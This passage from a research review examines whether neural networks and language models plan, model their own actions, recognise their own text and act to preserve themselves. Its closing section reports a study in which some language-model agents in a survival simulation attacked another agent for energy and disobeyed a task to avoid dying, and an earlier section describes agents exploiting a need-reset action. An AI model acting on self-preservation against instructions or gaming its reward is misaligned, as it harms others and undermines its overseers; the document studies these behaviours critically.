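One task is to decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The smaller model counts through the sequence in writing. A probe could predict its final answer with probability 0.51 after the second-last digit, which is about chance, and 0.97 after the last. The results for Qwen3-32B were nearly the same. On commonsense questions, probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning, but these predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues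 conclude that the models plan only a short way ahead and that they encode the answer only roughly, if at all, at the start.

The counting result shows that the model hasn't worked out the answer in advance, but it could still have a plan, just as a person can plan to count every digit without knowing the total. The study's other probes are more relevant to planning. Their top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but further ahead they did this mainly in tasks where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. A regular pattern also makes the even numbers in Hanna and Ameisen's example easy to predict. The probes were usually poor at predicting the length of the reasoning, and in two tasks where they succeeded, it simply depended on the length of the input.

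A language model agent can still plan far ahead in writing, even if its activations never represent more than the next few words. It can list three possible moves, work out what each would lead to and choose the best. If the agent's boundary includes the written text, its horizon extends as far as the futures it writes down and acts on. Okcu and colleagues' maze experiment suggested that such text can affect choices. An experimenter could test this more precisely by editing one predicted consequence in the text, such as which door is locked, and checking whether the agent changes its route accordingly.

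### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that certain agents need a model of their surroundings. Experiments on particular networks can't show whether every capable agent needs one. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. People also use the term for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

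The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change. The agent receives goals made up of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another. The theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and that, for every goal with up to n subgoals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

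In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a fish trying to swim through a gap in a reef succeeds with probability 0.7. The experimenter gives it a goal that it can achieve either by turning left first and then getting through the gap at most k times in ten attempts, or by turning right first and then getting through more than k times. Its first turn reveals which outcome is more likely. With k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35, so the fish should turn right. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it should turn left. The experimenter can infer the probability of 0.7 from the switch at 7 out of 10, having watched only the fish's first turns.

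An agent that sometimes chooses badly gives a less precise estimate. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.23 with 10 subgoals, 0.07 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,000. With 1,000 subgoals, the error is at most 0.06 even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one. To reach distant goals at all, an agent therefore needs accurate information about what its actions do.

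The result is different for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is optimal for goals it has to achieve with its next action, and prove that its choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. The choices show which action is better, but not how likely either is to work. Short-sighted agents therefore don't need a world model, though they may still have one. A network that predicts its surroundings in detail may still choose its actions by habit, so finding a world model inside it doesn't establish temporal depth.

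In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals and so didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents managed longer sequences of subgoals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For agents that randomise, the theorem requires a δ below one half and gives less precise estimates. These extensions bring the theorem closer to real agents, but it still assumes a fixed, finite set of states, which a language model working on the open internet doesn't face.

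Richens and colleagues say they proved that the agent's choices contain a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof only requires the agent to do well on a small family of goals. If someone printed the right first turn for each of these goals on a card, one could recover the fish's probability of getting through the gap from the card, even though following it requires no looking ahead. The theorem also does not mention free energy or curiosity, and it assumes the agent's goals are given from outside without explaining where they come from.

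An experimenter could combine the theorem with revaluation to find out whether an agent uses its model. They would recover the agent's estimate for the gap, change the current so that the fish gets through less often, and let the agent practise only one goal that involves the gap. If the agent has stored a separate answer for each goal, only its choices for the practised goal should change. If it plans with a shared model, its choices for other goals that involve the gap should change too.

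## Do trained networks distinguish what they caused from what they did not?

An agent has to know which events were its own actions to plan with a model of what its actions do. Suppose a fish feels water moving along its side. If its own tail stirred the water, the fish can infer nothing about other animals, but if it was lying still, a pike may be close. In Friston's theory, an agent's actions are among the causes of what it senses, so a fish whose model leaves out its own actions will mistake its own wake for a pike's.

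Friston and colleagues treat beliefs about one's own actions as the beginning of a sense of self. Strange particles have such beliefs because they must infer their actions from what they sense. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) points out that a strange particle can't infer that it is the agent. It can believe that a movement happened without believing that anything inside it caused the movement. To infer its agency, it needs a further layer with beliefs about its own lower-level internal states. The strength of its sense of agency is the mutual information between those states and its actions, according to its own beliefs. For a fish that turns left and right equally often, the mutual information is 0.368 nats if the fish believes that its intentions match its turns 90% of the time, and zero if it believes the two are unrelated.

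Experiments on networks have mostly tested whether a network uses its action to predict what follows, and whether a probe can read from its activations that it acted. Both are more modest than testing whether the network distinguishes what it caused from what it did not.

### What goes wrong when a predictor starts to act

A model that has only learned to predict others makes a mistake when it starts acting for itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of what the expert opened and found, but the records don't show where the prize was beforehand. While the model is only watching, it can correctly infer that the box the expert opens holds the prize.

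Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. Its record then shows that box 1 was the choice, and it draws the same inference as before and expects the prize with certainty. The correct probability is 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and the remedy is to treat an action of one's own as an intervention, written do(a):

after watching: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

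after acting: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

Here θ is the location of the prize, a is the choice and o is the result. The second line drops P(a | θ), the evidence that an expert's choice would have provided. An agent can learn from the results of its action, but not from having chosen it. Ortega and colleagues see a parallel in the brain, where the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command (an efference copy). This copy may be why people can't tickle themselves.

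*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to language models. A model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell", then treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote it. Douglas and colleagues describe a similar mistake about future actions. In a three-round card game, playing three diamonds wins for certain, while starting with a heart wins half the time, whichever cards follow. Most random players who start with a diamond lose. A model trained on random players and asked to act like a winner therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, because it predicts that its own later moves will be random.

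Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. The probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, because the model now plays the later rounds well and is retrained on records of that play. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining removes the self-delusions and leads to the best strategy in the limit. Their proof covers small decision problems, but it gives an exact reason to expect that a predictor needs to learn from its own actions.

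### Damping the effects of one's own movements

Brains respond less to sensations caused by a person's own actions. In *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle*, Idei, Ohata and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network could learn to do this by minimising free energy. A simulated robot moved its arm while a red object either followed its hand or moved independently. The robot's recurrent network had sensory areas at the bottom, an association area above them and an executive area at the top. It learned 24 movement patterns in each situation.

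After training, beliefs in the sensory areas changed less when the robot itself was moving the object. The difference held across ten networks with different starting weights (p = 0.008). When the hand and the object moved together, the association area represented both movements with a single cause and gave the sensory areas very confident expectations, which prediction errors could hardly change. The expectations became less confident when the hand and the object moved separately.

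Minimising free energy didn't guarantee this result. When prior beliefs in the sensory areas were weakened, the network didn't develop the damping, even though its free energy on the training data was lower than before. The experiment also can't separate causing the object's movement from merely moving in time with it. A useful control would have someone else move the object in step with the robot's hand.

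### Agency gain

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, proposes a direct measure. Ye's recurrent network has 192 units and predicts the next values of four noisy, wavelike signals. In most of the experiments its action is a number calculated from its own state, and the world adds twice that number to the first signal. Agency gain, A, compares two predictors that share the network's state:

A = prediction error without knowledge of the action − prediction error with it

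Both are squared errors. If the action is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the signal shifts by 2 in one direction or the other. A predictor without access to the action minimizes its average error by predicting no shift, which gives a squared error of 4. A predictor given the action has no error from this source, so agency gain is 4. If the action is always +1, the first predictor learns to add 2, and agency gain is zero even though the action affects the signal as strongly as before.

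Agency gain measures how much the variation in an action helps prediction. When Ye trained the action directly to increase this gain, the action settled at a nearly constant value and the gain disappeared. A different rule chose, from several candidates at each step, the action for which the two predictors' outputs differed most. The actions then stayed varied, and knowing them reduced prediction error by an average of 84% over five runs. This percentage is more useful than A itself, which depends on the signal's units. For a single signal with Gaussian errors, an 84% reduction would correspond to 0.92 nats of information.

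The formula does not refer to the self, though. A fish that could track a pike's movements would also predict the water better, so it would show a positive "gain" for something the pike did. In Ye's first phase of training, the actions were random numbers from outside the network. Knowing them removed 98.8% of the error, more than knowing the network's own actions did later.

Ye's matched control deals with this problem more directly. The control network's actions are random noise with the same average, spread and smoothness over time as the causal network's actions, but they don't depend on the network's state. In the main experiment, an additional training signal pushed both networks to encode whether they were currently acting. A classifier could then read this from the causal network with 95.3% accuracy and from the control with 91.9%. Ye removed this additional signal and ran both networks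 for another 5,000 steps. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 94.9% for the causal network but fell to 53.9% for the control, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Ye concludes that a network keeps a representation of its own action only while doing so helps prediction. The large gap has simpler explanations. The weights were frozen during those 5,000 steps, so the control couldn't have unlearned anything for lack of use. Its existing weights must have worked poorly on the new stretch of noise. The causal network's action is calculated from its state, so the state must contain information about the action, whereas the control's noise comes from outside. That noise also alters the signal, so representing it should help prediction too. Apart from the comparison of action rules, most of Ye's figures come from a single run.

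A harder test was whether the network retained a trace of having acted. For 50 steps after an action ended, a probe had to classify the network as "recently acted" rather than "acting" or "quiet". It correctly classified only 12.3% of these cases, below the 33% expected from guessing evenly among the three labels. This figure covers only the "recently acted" cases, so it isn't directly comparable with the 94.9% accuracy. Making the action stronger added only 1.9 percentage points, and a more complex probe did worse. Ye calls this the encoding gap, because the network can account for its action when predicting without keeping a readable record of it.

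The gap narrowed when Ye gave the network one more input, a running average of the size of its recent actions. The probe then found 56.5% of the cases. But the average fades by 5% per step, so it is still at 28% of its former level 25 steps after an action ends, which nearly gives the network the answer. The experiment shows that this small network didn't build such a record itself, even under direct training pressure. An animal gets a comparable input from its muscles and joints.

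An action can be read out without affecting anything later. *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work* (2026) makes this point about Ye's work and argues that experiences an agent caused should leave lasting changes in its behaviour. It reports such changes in a small network of spiking neurons. According to Ye, the paper also reproduces the comparison between the two predictors, so the comparison doesn't depend on Ye's type of network.

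### Agents that have to work out what they did

Ye's network needed a record of its actions as an input. Classical active inference, by contrast, assumes that an agent has no efference copy, meaning no copy of its own motor commands. The agent predicts the sensations of moving, its reflexes make the predictions come true, and it has to infer what it did from what it then senses. Many recent active inference programs drop this assumption and let the agent remember its actions.

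*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares agents that are told their own actions with agents that aren't. An agent that isn't told computes a separate free energy for each sequence of actions it might be carrying out, and sequences that explain its observations badly get a high free energy. For example, if a fish may have swum left into cold, deep water or right into warm shallows, feeling cold is evidence that it swam left.

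Ten agents that knew their own actions and ten that had to infer them each had 100 attempts to learn the way to a goal in a T-shaped maze. Those that knew their actions all succeeded consistently from attempt 33, apart from a few lapses, and the others did so from attempt 36. In a 3-by-3 grid, all the agents of each kind first succeeded at about the same attempt (37 and 38). Both kinds then became less reliable, and the success rate dropped further among those that had to infer their actions.

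An agent can therefore plan well without a copy of its commands, if it has a model of what each action would do. But it needs more computation, because an agent that doesn't know its past actions has to update its beliefs at every step under each possible action sequence, of which there were up to 64 in the maze and 256 in the grid. The tasks also made past actions easy to infer. The agents could always identify their current square, so once they had learned how actions lead from square to square, their path usually revealed what they had done. This would be much harder for an agent that couldn't easily tell where it was, such as a fish in murky water.

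### The prediction about language models

Every token a language model writes goes back into its input, so the model can easily identify the last token. But the input has no label showing who wrote that token. An operator can write the start of the model's answer (prefilling), and the inserted words arrive in the same form as the model's own.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compared this with delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. They argued that language models otherwise fit active inference quite well. A language model has a generative model of text, its training reduces prediction error, and its outputs affect the world because people publish them, follow its plans and connect it to other software. But it lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. A developer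 trained a new model perhaps once a year, and the training data included little of what the previous model had done.

Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways for the loop to close, each tighter than the one before. A model's published text could end up in its successor's training data, developers could fine-tune models on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from its own outputs and the replies. They expected a tighter loop to make models more self-aware and to give them a drive to change the world to match their predictions. To explain the first effect, they imagined a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. A good way for that person to find themselves on the screens is to wave a hand and see which figure waves.

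The companion post, *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*, describes the claim that models act on the world as borderline obvious, expresses moderate confidence that the loop will close, and labels the consequences speculative.

Other researchers put more weight on what AI systems lack. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) give five examples of how animals ground their models of the world, including the ability to tell outcomes they caused from outcomes the world produced. Animals learn by acting from the start. Most current AI systems first learn from data that someone else selected, and act only in a later, much shorter stage. Kulveit and colleagues had responded to an earlier version of this argument by saying that the difference was one of degree and might soon mostly disappear.

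### More confident on their own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether language models respond differently to text they generated themselves, called on-policy text. They measured the entropy of each next-token prediction, which is zero if the model is certain of the next token and 0.693 nats if it considers two tokens equally likely and rules out the rest. In post-trained models, entropy was three to four times lower on the model's own text than on other text. For Llama-3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web pages.

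Chat answers and web pages differ in much more than authorship, so the researchers also had five models answer the same 20 questions and then had each model read all the answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Predictable prose from one model wouldn't explain this, because every reader would then have low entropy on that model's answers. If each of the five sources were equally likely to come lowest for each reader, this pattern would occur once in 3,125 times. The result also held when all five models wrote and read as pirates or as scientists, although Llama's entropy was lowest of all in its default role as an assistant.

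The effect depends on size. It was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew steadily to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. It also depends on training, which the researchers could follow in OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from each stage:

| Training completed | Entropy on own text, in the assistant's turn | Entropy on own text, elsewhere |
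|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | No clear difference from other models' text | No clear difference |
| Imitation of example answers | Lower | Higher |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower, by a wider margin | Lower, by a wider margin |

G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to surprise. They appended one token at a time to a fixed text and measured how the model's entropy changed from H to H′. With S as the surprisal of the added token, the results roughly followed

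(H′ − H) / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β

On average, a token that a model samples from its own predictions has surprisal H, so the first term on the right is positive only if the token was more surprising than expected. The sensitivity a was about the same in every condition. β was near zero on web text, both before and after post-training. In chats, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected. But all the chat measurements came from the start of an answer, where one word can greatly narrow what comes next, so some of this difference may be due to position.

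The researchers confirmed the role of surprise by intervening on activation patterns that track how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the activations towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them towards low surprise reduced it. The researchers could also decode the entropy itself from the activations, but varying that representation across its full range changed the model's entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats. Like the maze moves that Okcu and colleagues decoded, this information can be present without controlling the output.

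### Topics settled in advance

Post-trained models also appear to settle on a topic before they write their first word. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. For all eight requests, the post-trained model's answers covered a much narrower range of topics than the pre-trained model's. A narrow range could just be a habit, so experiments that interfere with the choice are more informative.

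In one experiment, researchers started the model's answer with words such as "Haggis is". The post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher when these words followed an open request about food than when they followed a request to describe haggis. The pre-trained model showed the reverse, presumably because naming a dish narrowed down what might come next. The post-trained model therefore behaved as though the inserted words conflicted with something it had already decided.

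Llama could also report such insertions. G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50% chance that someone had written the start of its answer, and asked for a verdict at the end. In the five subjects where short insertions reliably triggered detection, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the model's stored activations for the user's open request with those for the matching specific request, so that the insertion fitted what the user seemed to have asked for. The probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The opposite swap after a normal answer could make the model report an insertion that had not happened. This worked in all eight subjects when the swap began at some point in the answer, and in five when it began at the first token.

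The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to evaluate that answer. The model therefore seems to compare the request with the answer only when it has to give a verdict. Swapping only the activations that track surprise and entropy didn't change the verdict, while swapping all the others produced the full effect. The model's explicit reports thus arise through a different pathway from the drop in entropy.

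An earlier paper by Lindsey, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), also reported that models tell intended from unintended outputs by checking the text against their prior intentions.

### Does low entropy amount to recognition?

The crosswise result looks like recognition, but two simple tables could produce the same pattern. Each table predicts the next word from the current one, and the only words are "rain" and "sun". After "rain", the first table predicts "rain" with probability 0.95, and after "sun" it gives each word 0.5. The second table is the mirror image. Left to write, the first table produces "rain" 91% of the time and the second produces "sun" 91% of the time. Their average entropies, in nats, are:

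| Reader | Text by the first table | Text by the second table |
|---|---|---|
| First table | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Second table | 0.65 | 0.24 |

Each table is far more confident on its own text, although neither has any information about authorship, because the text it generates stays in contexts where it is confident. A language model could show the same pattern for the same reason. G. and Lindsey suggest a similar explanation, in which training on the assistant's turns makes a model more confident there, so it encounters fewer surprising tokens, which makes it more confident still.

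Some of their evidence goes beyond this. When they kept the model and chat format the same but replaced its answers with a smaller model's, the patterns that track surprise and entropy pointed in almost entirely different directions. But a smaller model's answers also differ in style and quality. A better comparison would use passages from two authors, matched so that each token is equally surprising to the model, and check whether the model's entropy still depends on who wrote them.

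No such test could show that a language model distinguishes a sentence it wrote from an identical one that an operator inserted after the same prompt. The weights and the tokens determine the model's activations, so its state is the same in both cases. It has no efference copy beyond the words themselves and can only infer authorship from how well they fit what it would have written.

A model can become more confident after its own output without handling its actions correctly. If it chooses to write about haggis, it should become more certain about the rest of the answer, because the topic was its own choice. But guessing that Maxwell wrote a paper should not make it more certain about who wrote it, so low entropy after the guess could be the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. An experimenter could test for this by having a model guess a hidden fact and state its confidence,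 then comparing this with its confidence when a well-informed person supplies the same answer. A model that treats its guess as an action should be less confident in its own guess.

The effect appeared in OLMo-3 after two training stages that used text the model hadn't written, so closing the loop by having the model learn from its own actions wasn't necessary. This doesn't contradict Douglas and colleagues, whose proof concerns mistaken inferences about the world, not confidence. It is also compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that a tighter loop would strengthen self-awareness, since they didn't claim that nothing else could produce it. The last stage, in which the model did learn from its own outputs, widened the gap modestly, but its contribution is hard to isolate because it came after the others. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one pre-trained model with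 the same method for equally long, one on its own answers and the other on another model's answers of similar quality.

The results also do not show that a model acts to reduce surprise. When a model samples from its own predictions, the average surprisal of the next token equals the entropy of those predictions, so a more confident model has lower average surprisal on its own output. An operator can also lower surprisal by always selecting the most probable token. Active inference would require the model to choose between actions based on the inputs it expects them to produce, and none of these experiments gave it such a choice.

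### Other tests of self-recognition

No other group seems to have published a replication of the entropy experiments. In the closest independent work, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models directly. They found everyday questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the other option. When asked afterwards whether all the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never denied writing text that it had written. With the most explicit prompting, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning, although warning models in advance also increased false alarms.

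Whether models noticed an insertion was almost uncorrelated with whether they returned to their original preference (a correlation of 0.08 across models). Rewriting the inserted reasoning with a different model made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it, but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. This fits G. and Lindsey's finding that reports and behaviour depend on different mechanisms. The effect of rewriting on flagging also suggests that "recognition" depends partly on the style of the inserted text.

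In longer, more realistic transcripts, the models relied on even more superficial cues. Claude Opus 4.5 identified its own work well on coding tasks but performed close to chance on chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful runs. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them changed its answers considerably. When models only had to continue a conversation, they almost never mentioned that someone had replaced part of it.

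Earlier studies disagree about whether models can recognize whole texts they wrote. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 chat model could reliably tell its own writing from human writing, while the pre-trained version couldn't. They attribute this to the chat model's experience with its own outputs during post-training. They also found a direction in its activations that can make the model claim or deny authorship. *Know Thyself?* (2025) had ten models judge texts that any of the ten might have written. A model that always denied authorship would have been right 90% of the time, but most scored lower than that, and they were close to chance at naming the author. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews this work and notes that success varies with the prompt and the model.

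A model can tell its own writing from a person's much more easily than it can pick it out from the writing of nine similar models, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Neither task resembles the work of an agent, which reads a mixture of its own messages, files, web pages and tool output. Some of those files may contain text it wrote an hour earlier. G. and Lindsey point out that they tested only simple prompts and models well behind the frontier, and that nobody knows what happens to the effect when a model's own text alternates with other text.

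## Do artificial agents act to preserve themselves or to make their inputs predictable?

As part of self-evidencing, a system acts to stay within the states that define it. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* applies this to both organisms and machines, on the premise that an agent persists if and only if it keeps its sensory signals within viable ranges. This premise is plausible for a fish, but most software keeps running regardless of what it senses.

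To show that an artificial agent preserves itself, an experimenter first has to show that the agent's persistence depends on what it does, since otherwise it has nothing to preserve. The agent should also correct disturbances it never encountered in training, because a trained reflex could handle familiar ones. And it should give up reward to stay within its usual states, since otherwise it might be staying there only for the reward. A fish that left a patch of shrimps when an unfamiliar chemical lowered the oxygen would meet all three conditions.

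An agent that only makes its inputs predictable might fail, because the most predictable place is not always a safe one.

### The dark room

If agents minimise surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Hunger wouldn't obviously make the agents leave. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone repeat the philosopher Colin Klein's point that someone lying in the dark could predict growing hunger, and then death, perfectly well.

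Friston's answer relies on surprisal being relative to a model. An animal's model includes expectations about itself, some of them inherited, such as the expectation that it will not be dehydrated. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, most agents would therefore find being shut in a dark room very surprising.

The free-energy principle doesn't predict whether a fish will stay in a dark cave until someone specifies what the fish expects. Suppose the cave is always dark and a nearby reef is light 80% of the time. A fish that expects light with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 2.30 nats in the cave and an average of 0.54 on the reef, so it leaves the cave. If it instead expects darkness with probability 0.9, its surprisal is 0.11 nats in the cave and averages 1.86 on the reef, so it stays. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*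 makes the same point with a bat, which might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

Sun and Firestone think this makes the reply either false or trivial. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, the same explanation could cover anything they do. Sun and Firestone compare it with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it self-reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty.

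Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that the account is testable once researchers specify an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, because the organism's behaviour must then follow from minimising long-term prediction error. Seth, Millidge and colleagues add in *Curious Inferences* that an agent minimising expected free energy will leave the room to find out what is outside, even if this temporarily increases surprise.

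In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine a room where a drip and a thermostat meet every bodily expectation, and doubt that anyone would stay. They also describe a person who expects to drink too much on a night out and asks friends to prevent it. If predictions fulfil themselves, this prediction should lead to more drinking. The formula for expected free energy can handle the case because it separates the outcomes an agent prefers from those it forecasts. But this separation makes it harder to maintain the view of Van de Cruys and colleagues that desires and predictions are essentially the same.

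The dispute is easier to settle when an agent's designers specify its preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares four agents in the same grid world, whose preferences had either hard or soft goals, with or without intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how their actions changed the world. Nobody specifies the preferences of a trained network, so an experimenter has to estimate them and fix the estimate before the test.

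### Agents rewarded for being unsurprised

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only reward was predictability. The name stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. The reward at each step is

r = ln p(s)

where s is the current state and p is a model fitted to the states the agent has visited so far in the episode. If a fish has spent nine of its first ten steps in the dark, another dark step earns about −0.11 and a light one about −2.30. Whereas Friston's fish starts with fixed expectations, this one comes to expect whatever it has lived through. The agent also observes the fitted model, so it can learn to make its later states less surprising.

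In Tetris, the agent learned to clear rows and eventually played without dying, matching the performance of an agent trained directly to avoid death. In the shooting game Doom, it dodged fireballs. A simulated humanoid braced itself at the edge of a cliff and kept its balance on a pedestal while the simulation threw objects at it. In a haunted house, the agent searched for the doors to a safe room, accepting more surprise early on for much less later. It found this strategy only after the researchers added a bonus for exploring.

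These worlds are all unstable, meaning they keep changing even if the agent does nothing useful. In Tetris, for example, pieces pile up in ever-new patterns, and keeping the board nearly empty takes skill. To measure instability, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states visited by a SMiRL agent, a novelty seeker and an agent that acted at random.

| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
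|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (Defend the Line) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

A negative sum indicates an unstable world, where the agent's inputs vary without any effort on its part and it must act to keep them orderly. In Berzerk, acting at random already keeps inputs nearly as orderly as SMiRL does, so minimising surprise gives the agent little reason to learn. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

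Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared an agent that minimises surprise with one that maximises it in two simple worlds. In a maze where nothing else moved, the minimiser stood still, much as the dark room objection predicts. In a field of moving butterflies, it caught them, because loose butterflies keep producing new scenes. The maximiser reached the goal of the maze and avoided the butterflies.

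Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses before each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise, favouring whichever moves its entropy further from a random agent's. It solved the maze and Tetris, and caught more than half the butterflies on a large map. But where butterflies were so dense that a random agent caught many by accident, it learned to avoid them. Controlling surprise produced useful behaviour only where it also happened to serve the task's goal.

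The maze result is evidence against surprise minimisation as a general source of sensible behaviour, but not against active inference, because the agent had neither fixed preferences nor a term for information gain. Adding preferences does change how such an agent behaves. When Berseth and colleagues seeded the Tetris model with a checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its blocks towards that pattern.

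These agents don't meet the conditions for self-preservation. The humanoid resists shoves, but it was trained with shoves. The agents are rewarded for predictability, so they give up no reward by staying predictable. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added the SMiRL reward to an ordinary reward for managing energy demand, which made energy use steadier. That agent had to trade predictability against the ordinary reward, but its designers had set the balance by giving surprise a weight of 0.12.

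*Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025) describes a network that learned to balance a pole on a cart without any reward. Each cell in the network reduces its own prediction errors. The network learned about equally well whether or not failure triggered a burst of chaotic signals. The paper attributes the learning to the drive to reduce prediction errors, since a balanced pole gives steady input. The comparison rules out punishment as the cause, but confirming the paper's explanation would also require disabling the error reduction. The result differs from that of the Pong experiment on living neurons, where only cultures that received unpredictable pulses after a miss improved significantly.

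### Resetting the gauge

Some engineers build needs into agents. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews this approach, which rewards an agent for bringing internal variables back towards a set point. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Their three needs were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the agent earned reward whenever the sum of the squared needs fell. This sum started at 0.75, so an agent could earn at most 0.75 this way in an episode.

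Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. Agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet in every layout Metoyer sampled, solving the task yielded more reward than any strategy that left it unsolved, and the best strategies that were found used the reset once or twice on the way to the goal.

The agents kept acting almost at random, so they can hardly be described as devoted to their own satisfaction. This was probably because frequent resets left little reward for doing anything else. An agent choosing randomly among seven actions resets about every seven steps. At one of the growth rates Metoyer used, a need reaches only 0.04 after growing for seven steps, and relieving it gives a reward of 0.002, compared with about 0.25 at the start. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, the agents solved the task in every run.

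An agent can therefore keep its readings in range without keeping anything else in range, as a fish would if it took a drug to suppress its hunger instead of eating. An experimenter has to check the condition that the reading is supposed to track. Metoyer's agents had no such condition, because they continued to exist however large their needs became.

### Language models that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight language models in a simulated world where agents had to act to persist. On a 30-by-30 grid, an agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 by reaching an energy source. Agents disappeared when their energy ran out. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

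In one test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added a sentence describing the agent as a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. Flash stopped attacking, while Pro attacked as often as before.

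The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure that lay beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o obeyed in 33.3% of trials, compared with 100% when the path was safe. The researchers interpret this as self-preservation overriding a task. But GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed, and on average they got only about half as far north as on the safe path, so many probably died before reaching the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had a reason to avoid the poison.

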